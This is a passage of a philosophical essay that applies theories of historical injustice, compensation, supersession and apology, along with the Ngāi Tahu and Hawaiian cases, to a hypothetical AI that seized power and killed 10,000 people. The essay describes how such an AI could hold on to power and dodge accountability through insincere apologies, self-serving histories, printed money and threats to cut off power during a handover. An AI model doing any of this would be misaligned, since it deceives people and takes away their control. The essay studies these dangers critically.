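The figure of 1,984 is not a reliable amount because it depends heavily on the interest rate. It would be about 878 at 1 per cent and about 4,581 at 3 per cent. But the relative sizes are informative. At 2 per cent interest, an asset that earns 5 units a year is worth 250, so in year 60 the town lost a claim worth 250 units and kept claims worth 898. In year 61, interest alone adds about 18 units to the debt, more than three times the yearly charge that has just stopped.

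So the AI can't escape most of what it owes by keeping the harbour until the town's claim to it lapses. The debt keeps growing until the AI pays it. If it pays the 898 units in year 60, it owes nothing more under these four headings and can go on running the harbour.

The compensation may also be too small if it leaves out lost opportunities. With the income from the harbour, the town might have built a shipyard and become rich. Waldron doesn't say whether wrongdoers owe anything for such losses, perhaps because he doubts anyone can know what the victims would have done. Butt would include these losses, as he does for the injured student who loses her place at medical school.

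### When the payer is innocent

Meyer and Waligore, who introduced the collection of papers that Waldron was answering, think his model of compensation doesn't work as he describes it. They argue that it would create many more claims based on the past than he realises. That is hard to reconcile with his view that justice should mainly be about people alive now and the burdens they would bear.

Suppose that settlers, rather than an AI, had seized the harbour, and that their great-grandchildren now depend on it. Waldron wouldn't make them give it back, because they need it. But on his view they still owe 898 units, more than three times what the harbour is worth. If they can't spare the harbour, they probably can't spare that much either, and the need that excuses them from returning it should presumably also excuse them from paying the whole debt at once. If they could easily pay the debt,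 it is less clear that they needed the harbour so badly.

Meyer and Waligore suggest that Waldron's model makes most sense as partial supersession, in which the claim to the thing itself ends and other claims remain. We still have to decide how much the great-grandchildren should pay. Truccone (2024), in *The Temporal Dimension of Justice*, argues that the demands of repair and of fair distribution can and must be reconciled. For the harbour, that could mean paying in instalments that never leave the great-grandchildren without enough to live on.

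Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, gives much more weight to the present. He argues that citizens' legitimate expectations strengthen the case for supersession, and that compensation should deal with the past in a forward-looking way. Someone who took this view would probably ask what the town still lacks because of the seizure, rather than calculate 898 units. If the town were doing well, she might conclude that nobody owed it much.

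That may be a sensible way to treat the great-grandchildren, but it is far too lenient on the AI, which is not an innocent heir with a family to support. The AI could steal a harbour, refuse for a century to pay compensation, and then argue that the town needs none because the AI provides good public services.

The AI has trouble finding anything to pay with, because nearly everything it controls is something it took or something people have since made with what it took. If it raised taxes to pay the town, people would be paying the AI's debt. To bear the cost itself, it would have to give up resources it uses for its own purposes.

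### Using the water without owning it

Even full payment by the AI would not settle what right it has to the harbour after year 60. The philosopher Julio Montero argues that need may entitle F's people to use G's waterhole without making it theirs. They might owe G compensation, and they might have to leave once they could meet their needs elsewhere. Montero is mainly concerned with the Qom, an Indigenous people in Argentina. He thinks they will often have to share their country with the descendants of colonisers and later arrivals, but that the state should respect the rights the Qom held before colonisation, provided everyone there gets a basic minimum.

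If the AI has only a right to use the harbour, it should plausibly pay the town rent. At a rent of 5 units a year, the debt in year 100 would be about 2,286 units instead of 1,984, and the town would still own the harbour.

The town might also keep some claim if supersession is partial or dormant, a distinction that Meyer and Waligore draw. Supersession would be dormant but not partial if F got an equal share of the water only until the rains returned, and merely partial if F could stay for good but on worse terms. They think supersession could become final if everyone had grown attached to the place over generations and expelling anybody would be wrong.

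If supersession makes the town's claim dormant, the claim would revive if a second port able to take the food ships opened in year 80. The AI would then be withholding the harbour unjustly again, and the yearly charge would resume. By year 100 the debt would be about 2,105 units.

Waldron resists any permanent discount on newcomers' rights, and he has a good case when the newcomers are innocent. Suppose F has paid G everything it owed and the supersession is complete. A woman whose grandparents invaded shouldn't have to drink last for the rest of her life. Unlike a debt, which ends when someone pays it, a permanent discount would pass to her children however much anyone paid.

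Montero can agree that she shouldn't suffer for her grandparents' crime. He can say that her right is limited because it rests on need, and that a blameless refugee who walked to the waterhole during the drought would have the same limited right. Waldron would presumably reply that G's right is limited too, since G was only ever entitled to exclude people while there was enough water elsewhere.

Neither side's argument helps the AI much. The AI itself took control, so a lasting restriction on what it may control wouldn't punish anyone for an ancestor's crime. The restriction could also remain after full repayment, just as a club can refuse to make an embezzler its treasurer again after he has repaid all the money.

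### Being injured and being wronged

Someone in the town must also be entitled to collect the debt in year 100. Harrison follows John Locke in holding that only people injured by a wrong can claim reparation. He accepts the awkward consequence that the victims' descendants have no claim if everyone's resources have run so low that the descendants would have been just as poor without the wrong. Any surviving victims would still have a claim.

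If only injuries count, the AI might owe its prosperous subjects very little for taking away their self-government.

In October 2025, Lambrecht argued that we should stop tying claims to injury. He compares two models of how a wrongful act gives someone a claim to redress:

- On the *injury-based model*, she has a claim if and only if she suffers an injury that results from the act.
- On the *wrong-based model*, she has a claim if and only if the act wronged her.

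An act can wrong someone without leaving her worse off. Lambrecht borrows an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a man lets himself into a stranger's house while she is away, sleeps in her bed and leaves without her ever finding out. The AI resembles this man, except that it stays in control and runs things very well.

Lambrecht grants that the injury-based model can avoid supersession by using Harrison's distinction, since a wrongdoer who can't return the land can still make up for the injury. But he thinks the model then faces two other objections. One concerns causation, and the other is the non-identity problem, which makes it hard to say that an old wrong injured people who owe their existence to it.

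Suppose a Black American is worse off than she should be and says slavery is the cause. On the usual test, slavery caused her disadvantage only if she wouldn't have suffered it without slavery. But without slavery, the US government might have adopted other racist policies that left her just as badly off. Lambrecht stresses that slavery may fail the test even if we know all the facts, because so many other things could have produced the same injury.

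Under a looser test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. Slavery passes this test, but so do many things that shouldn't. Suppose someone parks across your driveway, so you have to take the bus, and you are injured when terrorists attack it. The person who parked there wronged you and helped bring about your injuries, but surely doesn't owe you compensation for them.

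Defenders of the injury-based model could reply by using a test from tort law and asking whether the injury is of the kind that made the act wrong. Enslaving people is wrong partly because it leaves them and their children with nothing, whereas the danger of terrorists isn't what makes blocking a driveway wrong. The defenders could also say that the possibility of another wrong is a poor excuse for the first, just as an arsonist isn't excused by showing that somebody else would have burned the house down the next day.

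These replies weaken the causal problem but don't answer Lambrecht's more basic complaint. He finds it strange that we could be certain an act wronged someone and still doubt her claim because we question what caused her present troubles.

On the wrong-based model, the redress depends on what made the act wrong. Stealing a bicycle is wrong because it deprives the owner of control over something that is hers. The thief must therefore restore that control and also pay her bus fares, because otherwise the theft goes on interfering with her. The model still allows for compensation, but a claim no longer requires an injury.

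Lambrecht then deals with supersession in two steps. We first ask whether the act wronged the claimant. If it did, she has a claim to some kind of redress, and we then ask what kind is possible. Changed circumstances may rule out restitution at the second step, but she still has a claim, and the wrongdoer has to meet it in another way.

### Wronging people who aren't born yet

This works only if an old act can wrong people born later. Lambrecht sketches two arguments that it can, without endorsing the details of either. The philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that slavery wronged Black Americans as a type of person, by giving them an inferior public status. It therefore wrongs each person of that type, including those born since. Sanderson argues that colonial states violated Indigenous peoples' right to develop their own political institutions. Those institutions are still subordinate to the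 state, so the violation extends to people living now.

Some philosophers object that people who owe their lives to a wrong would have waived their right against it. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would agree if he could, and Ana, who wouldn't exist without the seizure, presumably has a similar reason to agree to it. Lambrecht answers that the point of having a right is that other people can't waive it for you. He adds that people like Ana have strong moral reasons to refuse, because they would also be agreeing to what the wrongdoer did to everyone else. Ana might be glad to be alive, but consenting to the seizure would also mean consenting to the killing of 10,000 people.

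A more serious objection concerns the first of Lambrecht's two steps. Sanderson argues that people have a claim now because the state still keeps their institutions subordinate. But Waldron thinks such an arrangement can stop being unjust when circumstances change. If it stopped being unjust in 1950, it never wronged a woman born in 1960, and she has no claim to take to the second step. Sanderson would deny that it has stopped being unjust, and he may well be right, but then his answer to Waldron rests on the present injustice and not on the wrong-based model.

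Kumar's argument is less exposed to this, because the law had already marked a whole type of person as inferior, whatever happened later. It also fits a takeover rather well, since the AI treated human beings as creatures whose permission it didn't need, and Ana is a human being. Heyd's objection to group claims doesn't apply here, because Kumar's claimants are individuals.

It is less clear that belonging to the type is enough. Suppose a king decreed in 1700 that left-handed people were unfit to own land, and his successor repealed the decree a year later. A left-handed woman today may think badly of the king, but it is hard to see what anyone owes her. Her claim would be much stronger if the law still treated her as inferior, or if she were still poor because of the decree. So the claim again seems to depend largely on what has happened since.

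Lambrecht also allows that later wrongs, such as the failures to pay that Sher, Boxill and Butt describe, may injure people now alive. The AI that seized the harbour committed such a wrong last year by refusing to pay for it, so the injury-based model accounts fairly well for the money the town is owed.

So Lambrecht hasn't shown that only the wrong-based model can escape supersession. The escape depends mostly on Harrison's distinction, which both models can use. But the wrong-based model has one clear advantage in the example, because it allows people to have a claim against a ruler who has left them no worse off.

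### What a year without a say is worth

We can estimate what a year without the harbour costs, because a harbour earns money. It is much harder to justify a figure for a year without self-government, such as 5 units per person. If we did add that yearly charge to the bill, it would continue after year 60, since the AI could have begun a gradual handover and didn't.

We might measure what the AI owes by results. Suppose people under the AI are 6 units a year better off than they would have been under the governments it overthrew. If the self-government they lost is worth only what it would have done for their well-being, the AI should subtract 6 units from its debt each year, and after a century the people it conquered would owe it compensation. Anyone who finds this absurd must think self-government has some value apart from its effects on well-being.

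We might instead ask people how much money they would accept as compensation. People raised by the AI, who had never had a say, might name a very low price, and others would refuse any amount. The average answer would tell us little about how seriously the AI had wronged anyone.

Lea Ypi's article *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) suggests why the pricing fails. Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because colonisers set up a political association with other people and deny them equal terms in it, not because it violates claims to territory. If the AI's rule is wrong for the same reason, a payment doesn't put it right, because the AI still makes the decisions after paying.

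A town that gets a fair rent for a harbour it can't have back is in roughly the position of an ordinary landlord, even though it never chose to rent it out, but people who get 5 units a year for having no say in government still live under somebody else's orders. If the payment settled the matter, the AI could govern for as long as it liked by paying it. The AI also controls the payment system, so it could credit everyone with 1,984 units tomorrow. Unless it gave up some real resources as well, prices would rise and nobody would be much better off.

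Money still has a use. The United States pays people whom its federal courts wrongly imprisoned up to $50,000 for each year, or up to $100,000 for each year under a death sentence. The figure lets the government pay something without a long argument over each prisoner's lost years, and nobody has to believe that a year of freedom is worth $50,000. A similar figure could cover the years in which the AI gave people no say. But a government that knows a prisoner is innocent has to release him, and can't keep him in prison and pay him $50,000 a year instead.

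## Acknowledgment and repair in practice, and what an AI ruler could offer

Governments sometimes pay people for a wrong without trying to match the loss. In 1988 the United States apologised to the Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War and gave $20,000 to each surviving internee. That was far too little to make up for a lost business and years in a camp. Waldron still defended the payments in the opening pages of his 1992 article, before he discussed supersession.

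Waldron thought the money showed, in a form Americans plainly value, that the injustice had happened, that their government had done it, and that these people were among its victims. He compared it to a present for a friend you have stood up. The present doesn't give her the evening back, but going to trouble over it shows you mean the apology.

Waldron also gave two reasons for remembering old wrongs. First, people's sense of who they are depends partly on what has happened to them and their communities, so erasing the record harms them. Second, when the record is forgotten, it is usually replaced by flattering stories in which the winners deserved to win and the losers have only themselves to blame. After an AI takeover, the AI would be well placed to write those stories.

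These reasons don't depend on whether the present arrangement is still unjust, so they survive supersession. In 2004 Waldron wrote that apologies and acknowledgments are "properly demanded" even where land doesn't have to be returned. But in the same article he describes himself as sceptical about the Waitangi Tribunal in his native New Zealand and the settlements that have followed from its work.

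### A tenth of a penny an acre

The preamble to New Zealand's *Ngāi Tahu Claims Settlement Act 1998* describes one such wrong in detail. The Crown bought most of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu in ten large purchases between 1844 and 1864, for roughly a tenth of an old penny per acre.

The price was only part of the complaint. New Zealand set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate Maori claims against the Crown. In 1991 the Tribunal reported that the Crown had also failed to set aside land the tribe had asked to keep, preserve its access to its food-gathering places, and protect its right to all its *pounamu*, or greenstone. The tribe had sold some of the land partly because it expected schools and hospitals, which the Crown was slow to provide.

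Ngāi Tahu had been protesting since the 1840s. Some official inquiries dismissed the complaints after a cursory look. Those that investigated in detail mostly found the complaints valid, but the Crown didn't put things right. In 1944 Parliament passed a settlement without consulting the tribe, which went on pressing its claim. The Tribunal couldn't consider claims that old until Parliament widened its remit in 1985.

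The Tribunal thought the Crown should have restored enough land for the tribe's future development, which is much less than the 34.5 million acres the Crown had bought. Talks began in 1991, and Ngāi Tahu never asked for private land or homes. In 1994 the Crown unilaterally suspended the talks. The tribe won court orders that stopped the Crown from selling South Island assets that a settlement might need. Talks resumed in 1996, and the two sides signed a deed in 1997. The tribe received $170 million in cash or land, according to *Ngāi Tahu settlement* (2010) in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. That is about five New Zealand dollars for each acre the Crown had bought.

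Partial supersession would look much like this. Most of the land stays with its current owners and nobody loses a home, but the Crown still pays something for what it did. Waldron's theory could support this result, whatever he thinks of the process.

Ngāi Tahu's *The Apology* describes how both sides worked on the wording of the Crown's apology, which confirmed that the claims seven generations had pursued were valid. The apology is unusually specific. In it, the Crown admits particular breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, quotes a petition that Matiaha Tiramōrehu sent to Queen Victoria in 1857, and accepts that its bad faith kept the tribe poor for generations. The Crown also recognises that Ngāi Tahu holds *rangatiratanga*, roughly chiefly authority, within its territory.

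The Act could take effect only if the tribe's governing body told the prime minister in writing within six months that it found the Act acceptable. Otherwise, the Act would lapse. So the government couldn't on its own declare the matter closed, as it had tried to do in 1944.

The effect of recognising rangatiratanga is less clear, since the Crown went on governing the South Island. *Critically Analyse the Ngāi Tahu Settlement and Its Impact* (Oh, 2025), a student essay from the University of Auckland, notes that scholars increasingly ask whether such settlements restore that authority or reassert the Crown's sovereignty in a new form. In 2025 a group of Ngāi Tahu leaders took the Crown to trial, asking the High Court to recognise the tribe's rangatiratanga over fresh water in its territory.

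### Six verbs

The Hawaiian case is closer to a takeover because the conspirators seized a government. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 103-150* (1993) recounts the overthrow. In January 1893 the American minister to Hawaii, John L. Stevens, plotted with a small group of non-Hawaiian residents against Queen Liliuokalani. American naval forces landed on 16 January, and the plotters deposed her the next day. To avoid bloodshed, she yielded under protest to the United States, not to the new government, and only until the United States undid what its representatives had done.

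A former congressman, James Blount, investigated and found those representatives responsible. In December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the country had done "a substantial wrong" and called for restoring the monarchy.

Reversing the overthrow would have been fairly simple then, because the queen was alive and less than a year had passed. But the new government refused to give up power and lobbied for a second investigation, by a Senate committee, where its own members defended the overthrow. In 1898 the United States annexed the islands and acquired 1.8 million acres of crown, government and public land without Native Hawaiians' consent and without compensating them.

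Congress apologised for the overthrow on its centenary in 1993 (year 100 in the example), and for depriving Native Hawaiians of their right to self-determination. It added that nothing in the resolution settled any claims against the United States.

The legal effect of these words became important when a state agency wanted to build affordable housing on former crown land on Maui. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state body that manages money from such land for Native Hawaiians, asked the agency to state that Native Hawaiian claims to the land survived. The agency refused because nobody would insure the title if it made that statement. Hawaii's highest court relied heavily on the apology and blocked the sale of any former crown lands until the claims were resolved.

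The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed this in *Hawaii v. Office of Hawaiian Affairs* (2009). It held that the six verbs in the main part of the resolution, among them "acknowledge", "apologize" and "urge", were all "conciliatory or precatory", meaning that they soothed or expressed a wish. Congress doesn't create rights with such words. The preamble's statement that Native Hawaiians had never directly relinquished their claims had no legal force either. The Court contrasted this apology with those to the internees and to people harmed by radiation from nuclear tests, both of which came with money.

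The Court decided only that Congress's apology gave Native Hawaiians nothing they could enforce. It did not decide whether they have a just claim to the land. A country can therefore admit that it helped to overthrow another's government and still keep everything it gained.

*Hawaii v. Office of Hawaiian Affairs* (2009), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the ruling of the same name, notes that some people see official apologies as important steps towards reconciliation and others as empty rhetoric. The Hawaiian apology gives some support to both views. It didn't stop the sale of any land, but people have continued to use it. Later in 2009 Hawaii's legislature passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote in both houses for any sale of these lands.

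The US Army's leases on training areas on Oʻahu and Hawaiʻi Island expire in 2029. ACLU of Hawaiʻi's *Stewardship at Stake* (2026) describes concerns about how military use affects Native Hawaiian cultural practices. The training areas are former crown and government land, and the Office of Hawaiian Affairs insists on a formal role in any decision about them. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *H.R. No. 121* (2026) cites the apology in urging the governor to protect such land if the federal government tries to take it by compulsory purchase.

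Earlier repairs can be challenged too. Since the 1920s the Hawaiian Homes Commission Act has set aside land in trust for Native Hawaiians to live on. In the County of Kauaʻi's *Council reaffirms Native Hawaiians; opposes Ryan v Watson lawsuit*, the council's chair warns that a lawsuit now threatens that law.

### An apology that leaves everything in place

Glen Coulthard, the Dene theorist who described settler societies as permanently acquisitive, thinks official reconciliation can do damage. Canada's prime minister apologised in 2008 for the residential schools, but in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014) Coulthard objects that the state treats colonialism as a sad chapter that is now over while it still controls the land. This makes the remaining problem seem to be that Indigenous people need to heal and get over their anger. Coulthard thinks their anger can be a reasonable response to an ongoing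 wrong.

Coulthard draws on Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonial rule. He argues that when a ruler grants recognition on its own terms, the subject gets some respect but remains a subject. He would rather Indigenous peoples put their effort into rebuilding their own laws and institutions than into seeking the state's approval.

The Ngāi Tahu case partly supports him, since the Crown still makes the law in the South Island. But the Crown would probably have stayed in charge without the apology, so the case doesn't show that the apology helped it do so. The settlement also gave the tribe its own resources. Its leaders were still asking for more authority in 2025, which shows that people can accept an apology without giving up their other demands.

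Waldron could add that leaving a structure in place is objectionable only if the structure is unjust. Coulthard believes it is, but he has to argue for that separately. Coulthard's warning seems most persuasive where the party that apologises can also decide the matter is closed.

An AI ruler could do that. It could also offer excellent counselling to anyone still upset about year 0, and treat any remaining anger as a medical problem. Its subjects would struggle to follow Coulthard's advice to turn to institutions of their own, because by year 100 most of them have none.

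### Who would apologise

Bennett (2026), in *The Relevance of Apology to Reparations for Historical Injustice*, argues that a full apology requires much more than saying sorry, including a commitment to reform and some burdensome effort to make amends. He imagines a young man, Bryson, who was in a drunken crowd that trampled some gardens and kept the neighbours awake. By the time Bryson apologises, the residents have repaired the damage, and he has no money. He offers to work in their gardens, and says that if nobody accepts he will trim their hedges anyway.

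Bryson isn't compensating anyone, and he doesn't know exactly whom he kept awake. Bennett thinks he still owes the work, because it marks what he did as wrong. If wrongdoers owed only compensation, a person who destroyed his victim, leaving nobody to compensate, would owe nothing.

This helps with the man among the 10,000 dead who had no family or friends. Under the argument from unpaid compensation, the AI owed nobody anything for killing him. On Bennett's view, it still has to acknowledge that it killed him and make a sacrifice because of it, perhaps for the people he was trying to protect.

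An AI could apologise as the holder of an office, even if it cannot feel the sorrow that a sincere apology would seem to require. The Crown expressed "profound regret" to Ngāi Tahu, though it is an office and feels nothing, and none of the officials who bought the land was alive in 1997. Bennett thinks European governments can owe apologies for slavery if they are continuous enough with the governments of earlier centuries, as they must be if old treaties still bind them.

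In the example the same system rules throughout, so it is clear who seized power. But suppose that in year 70 the AI trains a successor, hands over everything and deletes itself. The successor can truthfully say that it never seized power from anyone. It is then rather like a company that takes over an old firm's assets and leaves the debts behind, which courts often refuse to allow. If it claims the old system's armies, treaties and right to be obeyed, it also has to answer for how the old system got them. It should apologise in its official capacity, though it can't confess to a seizure it didn't carry out.

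An apology from an AI ruler would also have to commit every copy that holds power. Suppose a thousand copies of the AI are running in year 100, all made after the seizure and all with the memory of carrying it out. None has a better claim than the others to be the one that did it. If one apologises while the other 999 go on commanding the army, people have heard from one member of the government and learned little about the rest.

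However, a copy made before year 0 and then left switched off might well have done the same thing, but it didn't, so it can no more apologise for the seizure than a burglar's twin can apologise for the burglary. The AI might also create a copy specially to express remorse and let people delete it. The AI would lose almost nothing, since it could make another copy the next day. If the copy had moral status, this would also be cruel.

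### Paying with something the AI would miss

The symbolic payments Waldron describes work because the money matters to both the government that pays it and the people who receive it. If the AI simply created the money, it would give up nothing by paying, like someone who stands up a friend and then gives her a voucher he has just printed.

Bennett explains that the burden matters because a wrongdoer who takes on what nobody could normally demand of him gives up some of his ordinary standing. So the AI would have to give up something it wanted and couldn't take back. It might hand a tenth of the computing power it uses for its own projects to a trust run by the families of the dead, provided that the trust controlled the buildings housing the computers. If the AI cares only about governing, then only losing authority would be a sacrifice.

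The AI would also have to say what the gift was for. Bennett points out that victims may reasonably feel insulted by a benefit from someone who won't admit what he did to them. If the AI doubled everyone's holiday on the anniversary of its seizure of power and called it a festival of progress, the victims' families might not want the time off.

### Whether anyone should believe it

The Caribbean governments' commission on reparations for slavery, whose demands Bennett defends, asks that a full apology include a commitment not to repeat the wrong. It is hard to see what that would mean for the AI, which has no need to seize power again because it still has the power it seized. It could promise not to kill anyone else who resisted, but people would have no way to enforce the promise.

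An AI ruler's words alone would be poor evidence of its sincerity. An AI that can run a civilisation can presumably write a moving apology without meaning it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that people are already bad at telling an AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones. The Crown's apology was easier to believe because voters could remove the ministers responsible for it and the courts had already made the Crown keep assets it wanted to sell.

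An apology from a ruler that nobody can remove would still have some value. If the AI admitted that it had no right to take power, later critics could quote the admission, and schools could hardly go on teaching that people had invited it in. The Hawaiian apology has been useful in this way. But people can quote that apology in courts and legislatures, and an admission by the AI would be much less useful if critics had no such institutions to take it to.

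### Four offers

Suppose in year 100 the AI is willing to make amends and asks people what they want. It could offer an apology alone, an independent archive and inquiry, a human veto over its decisions, or a return of authority in stages.

On Harrison's view, the AI should apologise at once, because an apology puts no essential service at risk. But the apology would not give people any more say in how they are governed. Congress, for example, apologised to Native Hawaiians for taking away their self-determination but left the islands' government as it was.

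An inquiry would give people knowledge they can't get otherwise. It could name the dead, work out who gave which orders in year 0, and find out whether the dependence of year 60 was accidental or planned. The histories of New Zealand and Hawaii suggest that much depends on how an inquiry is set up. Quick inquiries into Ngāi Tahu's complaints tended to dismiss them, while thorough ones tended to uphold them. In Hawaii, Blount blamed the American representatives, but the Senate committee then gave the plotters a friendlier hearing. So the investigators would need plenty of time, access to the AI's logs, and staff the AI didn't choose. They would also need a remit that went back to year 0. The Waitangi Tribunal lacked an equivalent remit for its first ten years.

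But the inquiry would leave the AI in charge, and the AI could ignore the findings. Ngāi Tahu had the Tribunal's findings in 1991 and still needed a court to stop the Crown from selling the assets.

A veto would be the first of these offers to change who decides. If an elected assembly could block any new law, the AI would have to take account of what people wanted. But the assembly could block only changes, and the AI has already had a century to arrange everything to its liking. Hawaii's two-thirds rule has the same limit, since it makes it harder for the state to sell more land but doesn't return any.

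A fairly simple way to strengthen the veto would be to have every major law expire after ten years unless the assembly renewed it. People could then gradually undo the AI's arrangements by declining to renew them. They would still need some way to enforce a refusal, because if the AI commanded every army, they would be relying on it to respect the vote.

A staged return deals with this by also transferring the means of enforcement, but the order is difficult to get right. If the AI keeps the army until last, it can cancel the process in the final year. If it gives up the army first, but nobody else can run the power stations, it can still get its way by threatening to switch them off.

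Going region by region would probably be better. Suppose the world has ten regions and each takes two years. The first trains its engineers in advance, then takes over its police, courts, power and hospitals together, while the other nine stand ready to send food and electricity. If something goes badly wrong, it affects a tenth of the population, and the later regions can learn from it. By year 110 half the world can defend itself and run its own power supply, so it would be much harder for the AI to break its promise. In year 120 voters may decide to keep the AI on to run the grid, under a contract they can end.

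The regions needn't follow the borders of year 0. Ngāi Tahu could ask for authority over its own territory instead of waiting for a restored New Zealand government to give it some.

The people of each region should also decide when to slow down, since they are the ones who would lose their electricity. If the AI could pause the process whenever it thought services were at risk, it could always find a risk. The people might misjudge the decision, and some might die as a result. That is a serious danger and a reason to train more engineers before starting, but people could choose to accept it for themselves.

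This plan has dangers that the other three offers lack. Ten regions with armies might fight each other, and the AI might reasonably fear that the last region would destroy it in revenge. People could promise it protected hardware and a fair hearing, as negotiators have often offered safety to rulers who agreed to step down. Such a promise may be hard to make to a system that killed 10,000 people, but it could save many more lives if the AI would otherwise never give up power.

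The AI would probably want finality in return. Ngāi Tahu agreed to treat its historical claims as settled, and the people of year 100 might agree to close theirs for money. But if they signed while the AI still controlled the courts and the food supply, the agreement would resemble the 1944 settlement more than the 1998 one. They could accept the apology and the first payments in year 100 but wait to sign the final agreement until year 120, when they would be able to refuse.
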